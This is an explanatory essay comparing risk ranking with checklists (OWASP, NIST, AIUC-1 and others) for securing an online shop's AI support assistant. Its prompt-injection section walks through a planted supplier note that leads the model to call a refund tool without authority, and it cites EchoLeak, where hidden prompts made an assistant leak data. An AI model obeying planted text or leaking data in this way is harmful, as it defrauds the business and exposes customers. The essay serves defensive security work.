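# Risk Ranking and Fixed Checklists in Securing AI Applications

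## The parts of an AI application and two ways to decide what to secure

An AI application is software that contains an AI model together with its prompts, data sources, tools and interfaces. Securing one means finding the weaknesses an attacker could use and deciding which to fix, usually without enough time and money to fix them all.

Security teams can decide what to secure in two main ways. In risk ranking, a team estimates how likely each kind of attack is on its own system and how much harm it would do, then addresses the worst risks first. With a fixed checklist, every system in scope must have the same set of protections, and the team marks each protection as met or not met. A team can also combine the two.

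### An online shop's support assistant

An online shop might have a support assistant on its website. When a customer types a question, the application searches the shop's help documents for passages that resemble it. The application passes these to a language model (a model that generates text), along with the question and instructions that the customer never sees. The model's answer appears on the page. The model can also call two tools, which are ordinary software that it triggers by writing a request in a set format. One looks up orders and the other pays refunds. The assistant keeps no memory from one conversation to the next.

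Each component, meaning each separable part of the application, can have its own weakness.

| Component | What it does | One weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Message channel | Takes in text from anyone who visits the site | It has no limit on the length or number of messages, so an attacker can run up the shop's bill |
| Document store | Holds help pages and suppliers' product notes | Suppliers can add notes that nobody at the shop reviews |
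| Model | Writes answers and tool requests | It cannot reliably tell the shop's instructions from other text |
| Hidden instructions | Give the model the refund rules and the format for calling tools | They include the password for the order database |
| Lookup tool | Fetches an order by its number | It returns any customer's order, whoever is asking |
| Refund tool | Sends money to a customer's card | It pays any amount without staff approval |
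| Web page | Displays the answers | It runs any code that an answer happens to contain |
| Third-party packages | Supply code that the shop's developers did not write | One of them comes from an attacker |

The last weakness has a new variant. AI coding assistants sometimes invent plausible names for packages that do not exist. Attackers register those names in advance, so a developer who follows the suggestion installs malicious code. HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a guide from a company that trains security testers, calls this slopsquatting. Most of the other weaknesses would look familiar to anyone who has tested websites. HackerDNA reports that the problem it finds most often in real deployments is a tool whose account has far more access than the feature needs. The guide gives no counts for this, so it is a practitioner's impression.

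Every entry in the right-hand column is a vulnerability, a weakness that an attacker can use to cause harm. For the refund tool, the vulnerability is the missing approval step. Likelihood is the probability that someone successfully exploits it over a stated period, such as the next twelve months. The estimate means little without a period, because an attack that is unlikely this week can be almost certain over five years. Impact is the harm a successful attack would cause, which here is the money paid out and the staff time spent recovering it. Risk combines likelihood and impact. A weakness that attackers exploit every week for a few dollars may matter less than one they are unlikely to find but that would expose every customer's address.

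A control is a measure that lowers likelihood or impact. If the shop lets only logged-in customers use the assistant, fewer people can attempt a false refund, and the likelihood falls. If staff must approve every refund above $50, an attacker who succeeds takes less each time, and the impact falls.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is attacker-supplied text that a model treats as instructions. Suppose a dishonest supplier adds a line to a kettle's product notes saying that the shop has already approved a full refund for anyone who asks about descaling. An accomplice who bought the kettle later asks the assistant how to descale it and gives an order number. The application retrieves the notes, and the model treats the line as shop policy and calls the refund tool, even though the accomplice typed nothing suspicious and nobody broke into a server.

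Security testers call this indirect prompt injection, because the attacker leaves the text somewhere the application will later read it. In direct prompt injection, the customer types an instruction to ignore the refund rules.

The weakness is hard to remove. In SQL injection, an older and similar attack on databases, the attacker types a command into a field meant for, say, a surname, and the database runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent this with a parameterized query, which keeps the command separate from the value so that the database never runs the value. Language models have no equivalent, as Respan (2026), a company that sells testing tools for AI agents, explains in its guide to the OWASP list. The shop's instructions, the customer's message and the supplier's note all reach the model as one stream of text, with no enforced boundary between them.

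Steve Wilson, who founded that list, told the software security firm ReversingLabs that the community at first thought prompt injection was like SQL injection and could largely be avoided with enough care, but that he now considers it unavoidable. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo similarly told ReversingLabs that every available measure lowers the probability of a successful injection, but none reduces it to zero.

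This shifts attention to the components around the model. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* recommends that the systems behind the tools, rather than the model, decide whether an action is allowed. In the shop, if the refund tool used ordinary code to check whether the order qualified, it would refuse the kettle refund regardless of what the model had read.

Larry Maccherone, founder of Lumenize, agreed with the principle when speaking to ReversingLabs but expects security teams to respond by adding one approval gate after another. An agent, meaning an AI system that chooses and carries out actions through tools, behaves a little differently on every run, and Maccherone argues that nobody can approve behaviour before it exists. Maccherone would instead focus on detecting failures quickly and correcting their causes. The objection seems weak for a refund of a known order, because the rule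 is simple and the tool can check it every time. It has more force for agents with open-ended tasks.

### Risk lists, scoring methods and required controls

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free security guidance, has produced three AI security documents with different purposes but confusingly similar names: the LLM Top 10, AIVSS and AISVS.

The LLM Top 10 is a list of risk categories. It names kinds of problems that occur across many systems but does not measure them in any particular one. OWASP's older Top 10 for web applications is the same type of list, and OWASP describes it as primarily an awareness document, "the bare minimum and just a starting point" for anyone who wants to use it as a coding or testing standard. Its entries are risks, and a tester cannot easily check whether a risk is present. "Insecure design", an entry in the 2021 edition, is beyond the scope of most forms of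 testing. The categories have also become very broad; according to NVISO's *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026), half of those in the latest web list each cover more than 30 entries in CWE, the standard catalogue of software weaknesses.

AIVSS is a method for turning facts about a vulnerability into a number. It adapts the best-known scoring method, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10, to AI agents. According to the security vendor Spektion, AIVSS combines the flaw's CVSS base score, a separate score for agent-related risk, a multiplier for the threat, and a factor for the mitigations in place. The method was still at version 0.8 in mid-2026. In the same document, OWASP applies it to ten agent risks, including tool misuse and cascading failures.

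The Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS), published by OWASP, is a list of required controls. Version 1.0 has 12 chapters containing 191 requirements, each written so that a tester can verify it. For one requirement, the tester confirms that the credentials identifying an agent change on a defined schedule. The requirements have three levels, of which Level 1 applies to every AI application, including internal tools. Level 2 suits customer-facing systems and those that process personal data, which would include the shop's assistant, and Level 3 is for settings such as critical infrastructure. OWASP states that AISVS is not a risk management framework and defines no method of risk assessment. But it tells organisations to choose their level by the system's risk profile, so they make a coarse judgement of risk before they use the checklist.

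The LLM Top 10 lists the refund tool's problem as "excessive agency". A scoring method would rate it, perhaps at 8 out of 10. A list of controls would include a requirement that a tester can check, such as staff approval for refunds above a set amount. Moving from one of these to another takes work, so OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) links 51 vulnerabilities from four source lists to controls in 25 frameworks.

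In practice people blur the distinction. OWASP acknowledges that organisations have used its web Top 10 as a de facto standard since 2003. Respan observes that auditors and corporate buyers treat OWASP's material as a baseline, though none of it has legal force.

### The ten categories of August 2026

OWASP (2026) published the current edition of the LLM Top 10 on 3 August 2026 for developers, architects and security managers. It ranked the risks by combining a vote among practitioners with records of real incidents.

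| Category | What it covers | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt injection | Input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend | A supplier's note triggers a refund |
| 2. Sensitive information disclosure | Confidential data gets out through answers, logs, tool requests or other channels | A customer sees a stranger's address |
| 3. Excessive agency | The system has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its job needs | The refund tool pays without approval |
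| 4. Supply chain | Models, data or code from outside turn out to be malicious or altered | A package contains an attacker's code |
| 5. Data and model poisoning | An attacker corrupts the data that the model learns from or retrieves | Someone plants a false returns policy in the help documents |
| 6. Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use of the model runs up costs or stops the service | A flood of long messages exhausts the budget |
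| 7. Misinformation | Output is wrong but credible enough for people or software to act on it | The assistant promises a warranty that does not exist |
| 8. Hidden context exposure | Outsiders extract instructions, tool descriptions or internal rules | The model repeats the database password |
| 9. Vector and embedding weaknesses | Attackers exploit the similarity search that selects text for the model | The search reveals staff-only documents |
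| 10. Improper output handling | Other software uses the model's output without checking it | Code in an answer runs in the customer's browser |

The ninth category is named after embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage so that software can find similar passages. Respan treats this category as distinct from prompt injection because an attack can succeed even when the retrieved text contains no instructions.

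Real cases often fall under several headings. The kettle refund involves prompt injection, excessive agency and arguably poisoning, since the supplier corrupted a document that the application retrieves. Misinformation fits the list less well because the model can invent a warranty without an attacker, so it is a weakness in the application but only sometimes a vulnerability in the strict sense.

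Severity also varies widely within a single category. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an account by a web security vendor, rates hidden context exposure anywhere from informational to critical. Exposing the shop's hidden instructions would hardly matter if they held only a request to be polite, but it would be far more serious if they held a database password. Details that make a later attack more precise fall between the two. Meiri (2026), in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, draws on research at the internet infrastructure company Akamai covering more than 170 real AI assistants. Meiri reports that an assistant may refuse a direct request for sensitive information and still reveal which tools it has and what its limits are.

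### The model as component and the model as actor

OWASP keeps a separate list for agents, which Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario announced in December 2025 in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. They tied most of its ten entries to actual cases. The entries include agent goal hijack, tool misuse, memory poisoning, forged messages between agents, and rogue agents. For goal hijack, they cite EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts caused an AI assistant to leak data silently.

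The 2026 LLM list set a boundary between itself and the agentic list. The LLM list covers the model as a component inside an application, and the agentic list covers models that act, with tools to call, memory that lasts between sessions and downstream consequences. In *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, the software security company Mend.io turns this boundary into three questions about any AI component. Can it call tools or other systems? Does it carry information from one session to the next? What can it write to, and what depends on that?

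The shop's assistant calls tools, keeps no memory and can move money. It would fit fairly well on the component side without the refund tool, but that tool puts it partly on the other side. Many applications fall on both sides in this way, which is why the LLM list includes excessive agency. Respan reports that OWASP advises reading both lists in such cases.

### Where to start on a limited budget

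Suppose the shop can spare one developer for a month. That is not enough time to cover all twenty categories in the two lists and the long catalogue of testable requirements that supports them.

The developer could follow the list's published order. In a press release from OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity says the high position of excessive agency "tells enterprises where to start". But eight of the ten categories changed position between the 2025 and 2026 editions, while the shop's refund tool may not have changed at all. Respan advises going through all ten categories and naming the feature that makes each one reachable. If the team can't name one, either the category is irrelevant to the system or the team has overlooked something. The developer would then know which categories apply, but not how to divide the month among them. To decide that, the developer can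 either use the list to help rank the shop's own risks or work through it item by item.

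## The case for ranking risks by likelihood and impact

The argument for ranking is that the shop has only one developer for a month, so each day spent on a minor weakness leaves less time for serious ones. How serious a weakness is depends on facts about the shop, such as how much its refund tool can pay out and who can access it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes this argument for AI in general in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). NIST warns that trying to eliminate risk entirely "can be counterproductive in practice", because some failures will happen anyway and the attempt wastes scarce resources. It wants organisations to recognise that "not all AI risks are the same" and to deal most urgently with the risks that are highest in their own context of use.

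Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM in the Middle*, a review of threats to systems built on language models, that some attacks cost too much to be worth the reward, or take so long that the stolen data has lost its value by the end. A team that defends against these attacks first gains little.

OWASP bases its case on the differences between organisations. Its guide to rating risks notes that a vulnerability "critical to one organization may not be very important to another". OWASP had already applied this reasoning to its own list of web risks. *Top 10-2017 Details About Risk Factors* (2017) says that even a severe weakness may pose no serious risk if no attacker is in a position to use it, or if the business would lose almost nothing. *Top 10 2017 Note About Risks* (2017) adds that the list's ratings don't account for who might attack or what the business stands to lose,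 and that the list's purpose "is not to do this risk analysis for you". The same caution seems right for the LLM Top 10, because its order reflects votes and incidents from many systems but not from the shop's.

*CWSS v1.0*, a scoring system from MITRE, the non-profit that maintains the CWE catalogue, gives the example of buffer overflows in ordinary software, where a program writes more data into a block of memory than it can hold. Many developers rightly worry about these, but an individual overflow may matter much less if an attacker can't trigger it directly and the operating system limits the damage.

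### NIST's objection to checklists

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of its framework, warns that "Actions do not constitute a checklist". The Core has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST divides these into 72 subcategories, which a team could easily use as a checklist because most are worded as things that an organisation has in place.

NIST similarly says that the Playbook, which suggests ways to achieve each outcome, is "neither a checklist nor set of steps to be followed in its entirety". It says organisations can borrow as many or as few of the suggestions as suit them.

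One subcategory of the *Manage* function in NIST's Core says that organisations should prioritise the treatment of risks "based on impact, likelihood, and available resources or methods". The Playbook's page on *Manage* explains that resources for managing risk are often limited, so the more serious risks get more of them.

NIST's AI risk management framework is voluntary and covers fairness, privacy and safety as well as security. NIST is now revising it. In February 2026 the American Bankers Association, the Business Software Alliance and seven other associations asked the US Commerce Department to keep the framework's core structure. They called it "robust, flexible, voluntary and risk-based" in their letter, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026). Their members have invested heavily in the framework and have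 an obvious interest in keeping it voluntary. The letter is good evidence that companies like working this way, but it provides little evidence on whether they suffer fewer attacks.

### From a list of components to a list of priorities

The shop's team would begin by listing the support assistant's components. NIST asks organisations to map risks for all components, including software and data from other companies, so the list would include the suppliers' product notes and third-party packages as well as the shop's own code.

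Next the team diagrams how data moves between the components. In the kettle refund case, the diagram would show that a supplier with no authority over refunds can influence a payment. Someone who inspected only the document store would probably miss this.

The team then lists the threats to each component. Moia and colleagues use STRIDE, a set of six headings that helps a team think of different kinds of attack. For the refund tool, the team might list these threats:

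| STRIDE heading | A threat to the refund tool |
|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone poses as the customer who placed the order |
| Tampering | Someone alters the returns policy that the model reads |
| Repudiation | A customer denies requesting a refund, and the shop has no log |
| Information disclosure | An error message reveals part of another customer's card number |
| Denial of service | A flood of false requests holds up genuine refunds |
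| Elevation of privilege | A customer obtains refunds that only a manager may grant |

For each threat, the team estimates likelihood and impact. NIST suggests basing these estimates on how people will use the system, what happened with similar systems, public incident reports, and feedback from people outside the development team. The ratings can be in words. MAESTRO's *Risk Scoring Methodology*, a guide to scoring threats to AI agents, describes low severity as a cosmetic or minor problem, such as log messages that expose harmless metadata. Medium severity includes limited data exposure or a minor financial loss.

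Once it has ranked the threats, the team decides how to treat them. NIST gives four options. The shop can mitigate the risk of false refunds by requiring staff approval, transfer it by buying insurance, avoid it by removing the refund tool, or accept it. NIST asks organisations to document whatever risk remains. If severe harm is already occurring or is imminent, the risk shouldn't be queued with the others. NIST says development and deployment should stop until the organisation can manage it.

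The team ranks the risks again when something changes. If the shop gave its assistant a memory, for example, a false instruction planted in one conversation might affect the next, and last month's ranking would not include that threat.

### The OWASP Risk Rating Methodology

In OWASP's method, the rater calculates the rating from numerical scores, scoring a weakness from 0 to 9 on each of eight likelihood factors and eight impact factors. The first four likelihood factors describe the attackers, and the other four describe the weakness. If several groups might attack, OWASP advises the rater to score for the most dangerous one.

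The tables below apply the method to three of the support assistant's weaknesses: the unrestricted lookup tool, the refund tool that needs no staff approval, and the unlimited message channel. The scores are illustrative, and another rater could reasonably choose differently.

| Likelihood factor | OWASP's options | Lookup tool | Refund tool | Message channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill level of the attackers | None 1, some 3, advanced user 5, networking and programming 6, security testing 9 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
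| Motive | Little or no reward 1, possible reward 4, high reward 9 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| Opportunity (access or resources needed) | Full or expensive 0, special 4, some 7, none 9 | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| Size of the group | Developers or administrators 2, internal users 4, partners 5, logged-in users 6, anyone online 9 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Ease of discovery | Practically impossible 1, difficult 3, easy 7, automated 9 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
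| Ease of exploit | Theoretical 1, difficult 3, easy 5, automated 9 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Awareness of the weakness | Unknown 1, hidden 4, obvious 6, public 9 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Intrusion detection | Active 1, logs reviewed 3, logs not reviewed 8, no logs 9 | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| **Average** | | **6.75** | **6.375** | **5.875** |

A contributor to a discussion on the archived OWASP wiki explains that the skill factor measures how skilled the likely attackers are, and that more skilled attackers mean a higher risk. This confuses people because they may expect an attack to score higher if a beginner could do it. Here the lookup tool gets a 6 because people who harvest personal data can usually write a script, whereas a customer seeking a false refund may have little technical skill.

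OWASP divides impact into technical and business factors and averages each group separately.

| Impact factor | OWASP's options | Lookup tool | Refund tool | Message channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of confidentiality | A little non-sensitive data 2, a little critical or much non-sensitive data 6, much critical data 7, all data 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| Loss of integrity | From a little slightly corrupt data 1, through 3, 5 and 7, to all data totally corrupt 9 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
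| Loss of availability | Minor interruption of secondary services 1, minor for primary or extensive for secondary 5, extensive for primary 7, total 9 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Loss of accountability | Attacker fully traceable 1, possibly traceable 7, anonymous 9 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| **Technical average** | | **4.5** | **1.75** | **4.25** |
| Financial damage | Less than the cost of the fix 1, minor effect on yearly profit 3, significant effect 7, bankruptcy 9 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
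| Reputation damage | Minimal 1, major accounts lost 4, goodwill lost 5, brand damaged 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Non-compliance | Minor violation 2, clear 5, high-profile 7 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Privacy violation | One person 3, hundreds 5, thousands 7, millions 9 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| **Business average** | | **7.0** | **3.25** | **2.25** |

The method lists no zero for impact, so a flood of messages that exposes nobody's data still gets a 3 for privacy.

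An average below 3 is low, 3 to less than 6 is medium, and 6 or more is high. The rater then reads the overall severity from a grid.

| | Low likelihood | Medium likelihood | High likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| **High impact** | Medium | High | Critical |
| **Medium impact** | Low | Medium | High |
| **Low impact** | Note | Low | Medium |

OWASP tells raters to use business impact if they have good information about it, and technical impact if they don't. Rated on business impact, the lookup tool is critical, the refund tool high and the message channel low. Rated on technical impact alone, the lookup tool would be high and the other two would both be medium. The developer would then have no reason to fix the refund tool before the message channel, because a fraudulent refund costs the shop money but does hardly any technical damage.

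The change is larger in OWASP's own example, where a weakness with a likelihood of 4.375 and a technical impact of 7.25 would be rated high, but its business impact of 2.25 reduces the final severity to low.

Scores near the edge of a band need care. The message channel's likelihood score of 5.875 is just below the top of the medium band. If the likely attacker were a competitor with something to gain, the motive score would rise from 1 to 4, which would raise the average to 6.25 and the severity from low to medium.

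OWASP admits that the method's estimates contain a lot of uncertainty. Its guide opens with a disclaimer about years of debate over the skill factor and a list of alternatives that it calls more mature, popular or well established, including NIST's guide to conducting risk assessments. OWASP also encourages organisations to adapt the method. A military user might add loss of life as a factor, and organisations can also change the scores attached to each option or give some factors more weight.

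Even so, the method has advantages over an unaided guess. The rater has to consider who would attack and whether anyone would notice. The method also leaves a record, so a colleague who disagrees about the refund tool can point to the score that seems wrong.

### The same threat in different deployments

If ranking is worth the effort, the results should change with the system. Moia and colleagues tested this on paper. They reviewed 198 works on attacks and defences and scored the threats they found with both OWASP's method and CVSS 3.1. They left out OWASP's business factors because those vary between companies. Then they described four deployments and scored the risks in each with CVSS alone. The deployments were a company developing a model for a chatbot, a chatbot that runs on the user's own device, an application that uses a model in the cloud, and an agent that assists a user.

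The risk that an attacker impersonates a user scores 6.4 for the cloud application and 5.0 for the chatbot on a device. An attacker can reach the cloud application from anywhere, but to reach the chatbot, they must get hold of the device or put malware on it. However, the device's owner can take the model apart to study how it works, which Moia and colleagues count as a threat only when the model runs on the user's device.

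A CVSS score also depends on what privileges an attacker needs beforehand. "None" means that the attack works without an account, and "high" means that the attacker must already have something like an administrator's rights. Moia and colleagues discuss this for token wasting, in which someone steals a user's access key and runs up charges on it. They write that the score rose for the chatbot on a device because the privileges required fell from high to none. Their printed figures don't fit this explanation, because the general threat scores 6.9 with no privileges required and the version on a device scores 4.8. Still, requiring fewer privileges does raise the score if the other inputs stay the same. With their other inputs for the general threat, the CVSS formula gives 6.9 for none, 6.5 for low and 6.2 for high.

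CVSS severity scores don't capture some differences between deployments. Moia and colleagues point out that an attack by a malicious insider gets the same score whether a company runs the model on its own premises or in the cloud. They think the attack is more likely in the cloud, because the provider's staff may have access as well as the company's. OWASP's method does include a factor for the size of the group of potential attackers.

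The ratings also depend on the method. Moia and colleagues rated six threats critical with OWASP's method and none with CVSS. They also multiplied the OWASP averages for likelihood and impact and compared the products with the labels. One threat scored about 33 and was labeled medium, while another scored about 24 and was labeled high. The first averaged 5.75 for both likelihood and impact, just short of the high band on each. The second averaged 6.5 for likelihood, which is in the high band, and only 3.75 for impact.

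Moia and colleagues describe the scores as their own interpretations, useful for reference but not exact measurements, and did not check them against actual attacks. The study shows that a team can adapt its ranking to a deployment and that doing so can change the order of the risks. It does not show whether the new order predicts losses better or whether different raters would agree on it.

### Why the largest risk need not come first

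A ranking by likelihood and impact puts the largest risk at the top. OWASP concludes that teams should generally fix the most severe risks first, and that fixing less important ones "simply doesn't help the overall risk profile", even if the fixes are cheap. This seems wrong as a general rule, because it ignores how much risk a fix removes per dollar.

To compare costs with benefits, the team needs to estimate each risk in money. The expected yearly loss from a risk is the average number of incidents in a year multiplied by the average loss from each. Suppose the shop thinks there is a 10% chance each year that a malicious package leaks its customer records, at a cost of $1 million. The expected loss from this risk (risk A) is $100,000 a year. The shop also expects 100 false refunds a year at $200 each, so the expected loss from false refunds (risk B) is $20,000 a year.

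For $50,000 the shop could have specialists review its outside code, which would halve risk A. For $2,000 it could add a staff approval step, which would cut risk B by 90%. These figures are also invented.

| | Risk A: leaked records | Risk B: false refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly loss | $100,000 | $20,000 |
| Cost of the control | $50,000 | $2,000 |
| Share of the loss removed | 50% | 90% |
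| Yearly saving | $50,000 | $18,000 |
| Saving per dollar | 1 | 9 |

The saving per dollar is the expected yearly loss multiplied by the share of that loss a control removes, divided by the control's cost. Risk A is five times as large as risk B, but a dollar spent on B saves nine times as much in the first year. A company with $10,000 to spend should add the approval step, since it can't afford the review.

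The ratio may not identify the best choice when controls are expensive and a team can't buy part of one. With exactly $50,000, the shop can't afford both controls, because buying the approval step would leave it $2,000 short of the review. If it would otherwise lose the unspent budget, it should choose the review, which saves $50,000 a year, over the approval step, which saves $18,000. With $52,000 it can buy both. How long a control lasts also matters. If the review kept working for three years without further cost, it would save $150,000 for $50,000, and the shop would have good reason to pay for it after the approval step.

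The estimates don't have to be very precise. The two controls would swap places only if the shop's errors shifted the comparison by more than a factor of nine. If it had underestimated the chance of a leak by half, risk A would be $200,000 and the saving per dollar on A would still be only 2. Many real comparisons will be closer, which makes the quality of the likelihood estimate matter much more.

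OWASP considers cost when deciding whether to fix a risk, but not when deciding which risks to fix first. In its example, a company would need 50 years to recover $100,000 spent on preventing $2,000 of fraud a year, although damage to its reputation might make the fix worthwhile. NIST's wording about "available resources or methods" leaves more room for cost to affect the order.

A team can't do the calculation with OWASP's scores alone. A business impact score of 7.0 doesn't mean twice the dollar loss of a 3.5, and the grid's labels don't show how much a control would save. NIST has recently given more attention to monetary estimates. Its *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), a bulletin of 22 October, presents draft guidance on expressing technology risks, including those from AI, in financial, mission and reputational terms, so that executives can divide resources among competing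 risks.

### What ranking costs

First, ranking takes expert time. If the shop considered all six STRIDE headings for each of its eight components, it would have 48 threats, and scoring each on 16 factors would take 768 judgements. In practice the team would drop many threats quickly. OWASP also allows an informal version, in which the rater thinks through the factors, notes the few that most affect the result and skips the arithmetic. But someone still has to understand both the attacks and the business. NIST acknowledges that small and medium-sized organisations may face different challenges from large ones, and a shop with one available developer may not have anyone who can do this well.

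Risk ratings also need continual updating. A new tool, a new supplier or a wider group of users can make old ratings wrong. A newly published attack can do the same, even if the shop has changed nothing. NIST advises organisations to keep monitoring their systems and to recalibrate how much risk they will tolerate. A shop that updates its assistant every week can't repeat the full exercise every time, so it has to judge which changes are big enough to require new ratings.

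The most serious drawback is probably that raters are free to score an inconvenient risk low. Suppose the shop's managers want to launch the refund tool before the holidays, and an approval step would delay it. The rater lowers the motive score from 9 to 4, arguing that most refunds are small, and the financial damage score from 7 to 3, arguing that staff would soon notice large losses. The likelihood falls to 5.75 and the business impact to 2.25. The refund tool's risk rating drops from high to low, although nobody has changed any code and a sensible person could defend each new score.

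OWASP suggests tailoring its risk rating method by adjusting the scores until the results match ratings that experts or the business consider accurate. This can correct a badly designed scale, but it can also build managers' existing opinions into the scale.

NIST warns that people can game measures of AI risk. It recommends that organisations document the risks they have accepted and involve experts who did not build the system, independent assessors or both in regular assessments. An outside reviewer could then question why a tool that pays out money has a motive score of only 4.

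## The case for a fixed checklist

The shop's managers could get the refund tool past a risk ranking by lowering two scores. A checklist that requires human approval for payments would be harder to get around. Nobody at the shop approves refunds, so the tool would fail it, even if the managers believe fraud is unlikely. They would then have to build the approval step, leave the failure on record, or argue that the requirement doesn't apply.

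### Deciding without an estimate of likelihood

The assistant's hidden instructions include the password for the order database. A developer could move the password out of the model's reach in perhaps two hours, for $200. If a leak of customer records would cost $1 million, the work pays for itself within a year as long as it lowers the yearly chance of a leak by at least 1 in 5,000. It almost certainly does, so the shop doesn't need to work out whether the yearly chance of a leak is 1% or 10%.

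A fixed checklist suits many routine weaknesses, because the fix is cheap and nearly every system needs it. The argument for a checklist gets weaker as controls get more expensive. For example, a business can't sensibly decide whether to spend $50,000 on a review of its outside code without some idea of how likely a malicious package is.

The people who write a checklist still have to judge which weaknesses are common enough to include, but they do this once for all users, and they have probably seen many more AI applications than the shop's developer has. The developer then needs to know where the shop keeps the password, not how an attacker would extract it from the model.

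Checklists are also good at catching things people know they should do but don't. The Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI’s consumer IoT cybersecurity ‘conformance assessments’* describes an earlier European standard for internet-connected devices, which aims to stop elementary attacks on weaknesses such as easily guessable passwords. Every security engineer knows these passwords are unsafe, but it is hard to get every manufacturer to act on that knowledge. AI applications may have a similar problem, if HackerDNA is right that the most common fault in real deployments is a tool account with far more access than it needs.

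### Turning the OWASP list into 66 items

Aona AI's *OWASP LLM Top 10 Security Checklist*, a free template from a company that sells software for monitoring AI use, replaces each of the ten categories with between six and eight statements that a reviewer marks as pass, fail or not applicable. For excessive agency there are seven:

- Each tool has only the functions and permissions it needs.
- A person approves high-impact actions, such as payments and deletions.
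- Agents have their own credentials, separate from any human user's.
- Rate limits and budgets cap what an agent can do in a given time.
- Logs record every action in enough detail to reconstruct it.
- Staff can quickly halt an agent and revoke its credentials.
- For a purchased product, the vendor documents what the AI can do by itself.

The template has 66 items. Of these, 26 apply only to teams that build an AI application, 9 only to teams that buy one, and 31 to both. The shop built its own assistant, so it can skip the 9 and review the other 57.

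Each category also lists the evidence to collect. For excessive agency, this includes the action logs, the approval process settings and a table of each tool's permissions. Aona AI warns that a Pass without evidence is an opinion rather than a finding.

Aona AI says a review takes a focused team a few hours per system. Even if that is optimistic, it compares well with the 768 judgements that a full scoring of the assistant could require. But those hours can only cover checking whether each item has been done. For example, one item is that someone has tested the application for prompt injection before release. If someone has, the developer can confirm it in a minute, but running the test would probably take a specialist.

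Some items also leave a lot to judgement. Two reviewers could disagree about which permissions the lookup tool "needs", though they would probably agree on whether the hidden instructions contain a password.

The template also involves ranking. Aona AI tells users to rate each category's severity as high, medium or low, and to prioritise failures by severity and by how exposed the system is to untrusted input. If the shop failed 20 of its 57 items, the developer would still have to decide which to fix first. That is a smaller job than ranking every conceivable threat, because the developer already knows that all 20 protections are missing.

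### Three checklists for AI security

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) began as a voluntary national code. In the consultation beforehand, 80% of respondents endorsed the plan, and support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%. The government submitted the code to ETSI, a European standards body, which turned it into the standard EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. Adoption doesn't by itself oblige companies to follow the standard.

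The AI Controls Matrix comes from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that also publishes a widely used set of controls for cloud services. The matrix extends those controls to AI, so much of it covers topics such as data centres and encryption. Only 13 of its controls are in the domain on protecting the model itself.

AIUC-1 is a private standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, describes the July 2026 version. Companies can choose to have an agent certified, usually to show the certificate to customers.

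| | EN 304 223 | AI Controls Matrix 1.1 | AIUC-1, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 13 principles with 72 provisions, of which 49 are requirements and 23 are recommendations | 247 control objectives in 18 domains | 51 requirements, some of them optional |
| Who should meet it | Developers, operators and those who control the data | Model, cloud, application and orchestration providers, and AI customers | Companies that want a certificate for a particular agent |
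| How someone checks it | A companion specification explains how to evaluate a system | A questionnaire of 320 questions, with or without an outside audit | Outside auditors review the controls, and AIUC tests the agent |

Under ETSI's definitions the shop would have all three roles, since it builds the assistant, runs it and controls the help documents.

The lists differ in size mostly because of what each leaves out. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) compares the Alliance's matrix with an earlier 2026 version of AIUC-1 and finds that AIUC-1 fully covers 70 of the matrix's 247 control objectives, partly covers 73 and omits 104. Of those omissions, 97 concern areas such as physical security and staff vetting, which AIUC-1 deliberately leaves to general security standards.

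Bregkou, who works for the Alliance, also compared the matrix with NIST's AI risk framework and its companion document on generative AI. The two NIST documents have no counterpart for 110 of the matrix's 247 objectives. Bregkou expected this because the documents are "risk frameworks, not control catalogs". In the shop's case, a risk ranking can show that the lookup tool is the worst problem, but the developer has to look elsewhere for what to do about it.

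### From scope to renewal

Certification starts with defining the scope, because a certificate is informative only about what it covers. To certify the support assistant under AIUC-1, the shop would specify the model version, the hidden instructions, the two tools and what each tool may do. AIUC points out that assessing the underlying model alone can't establish whether a particular deployment is properly controlled. A company with several agents typically begins with the riskiest, according to the Cloud Security Alliance.

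Next the shop selects the requirements that apply and puts the controls in place. AIUC uses an unauthorised refund as its example. The control objective is that the agent can use only approved tools, within its transaction limits. As evidence, the company provides the settings that authorise each tool, the payment limits, and records of tool requests. An independent tester then tries to make the agent take unauthorised actions and reach restricted data.

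Outside auditors examine the evidence. Sensiba, an accounting firm with provisional accreditation for this work, says auditors must review the live system's code, settings and logs, and the agent must be tested with thousands of hostile prompts before it can get a certificate. If the tester finds a way to trigger a false refund, the shop fixes it and the tester tries again. The Cloud Security Alliance says the assessment takes most organisations four to eight weeks.

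AIUC issues the certificate after reviewing the results. Outside tests continue at least every three months, with a full reassessment each year. This is a heavy commitment for a small shop, and it weakens the claim that checklists work without scarce experts, although the shop could at least hire the experts for a defined task.

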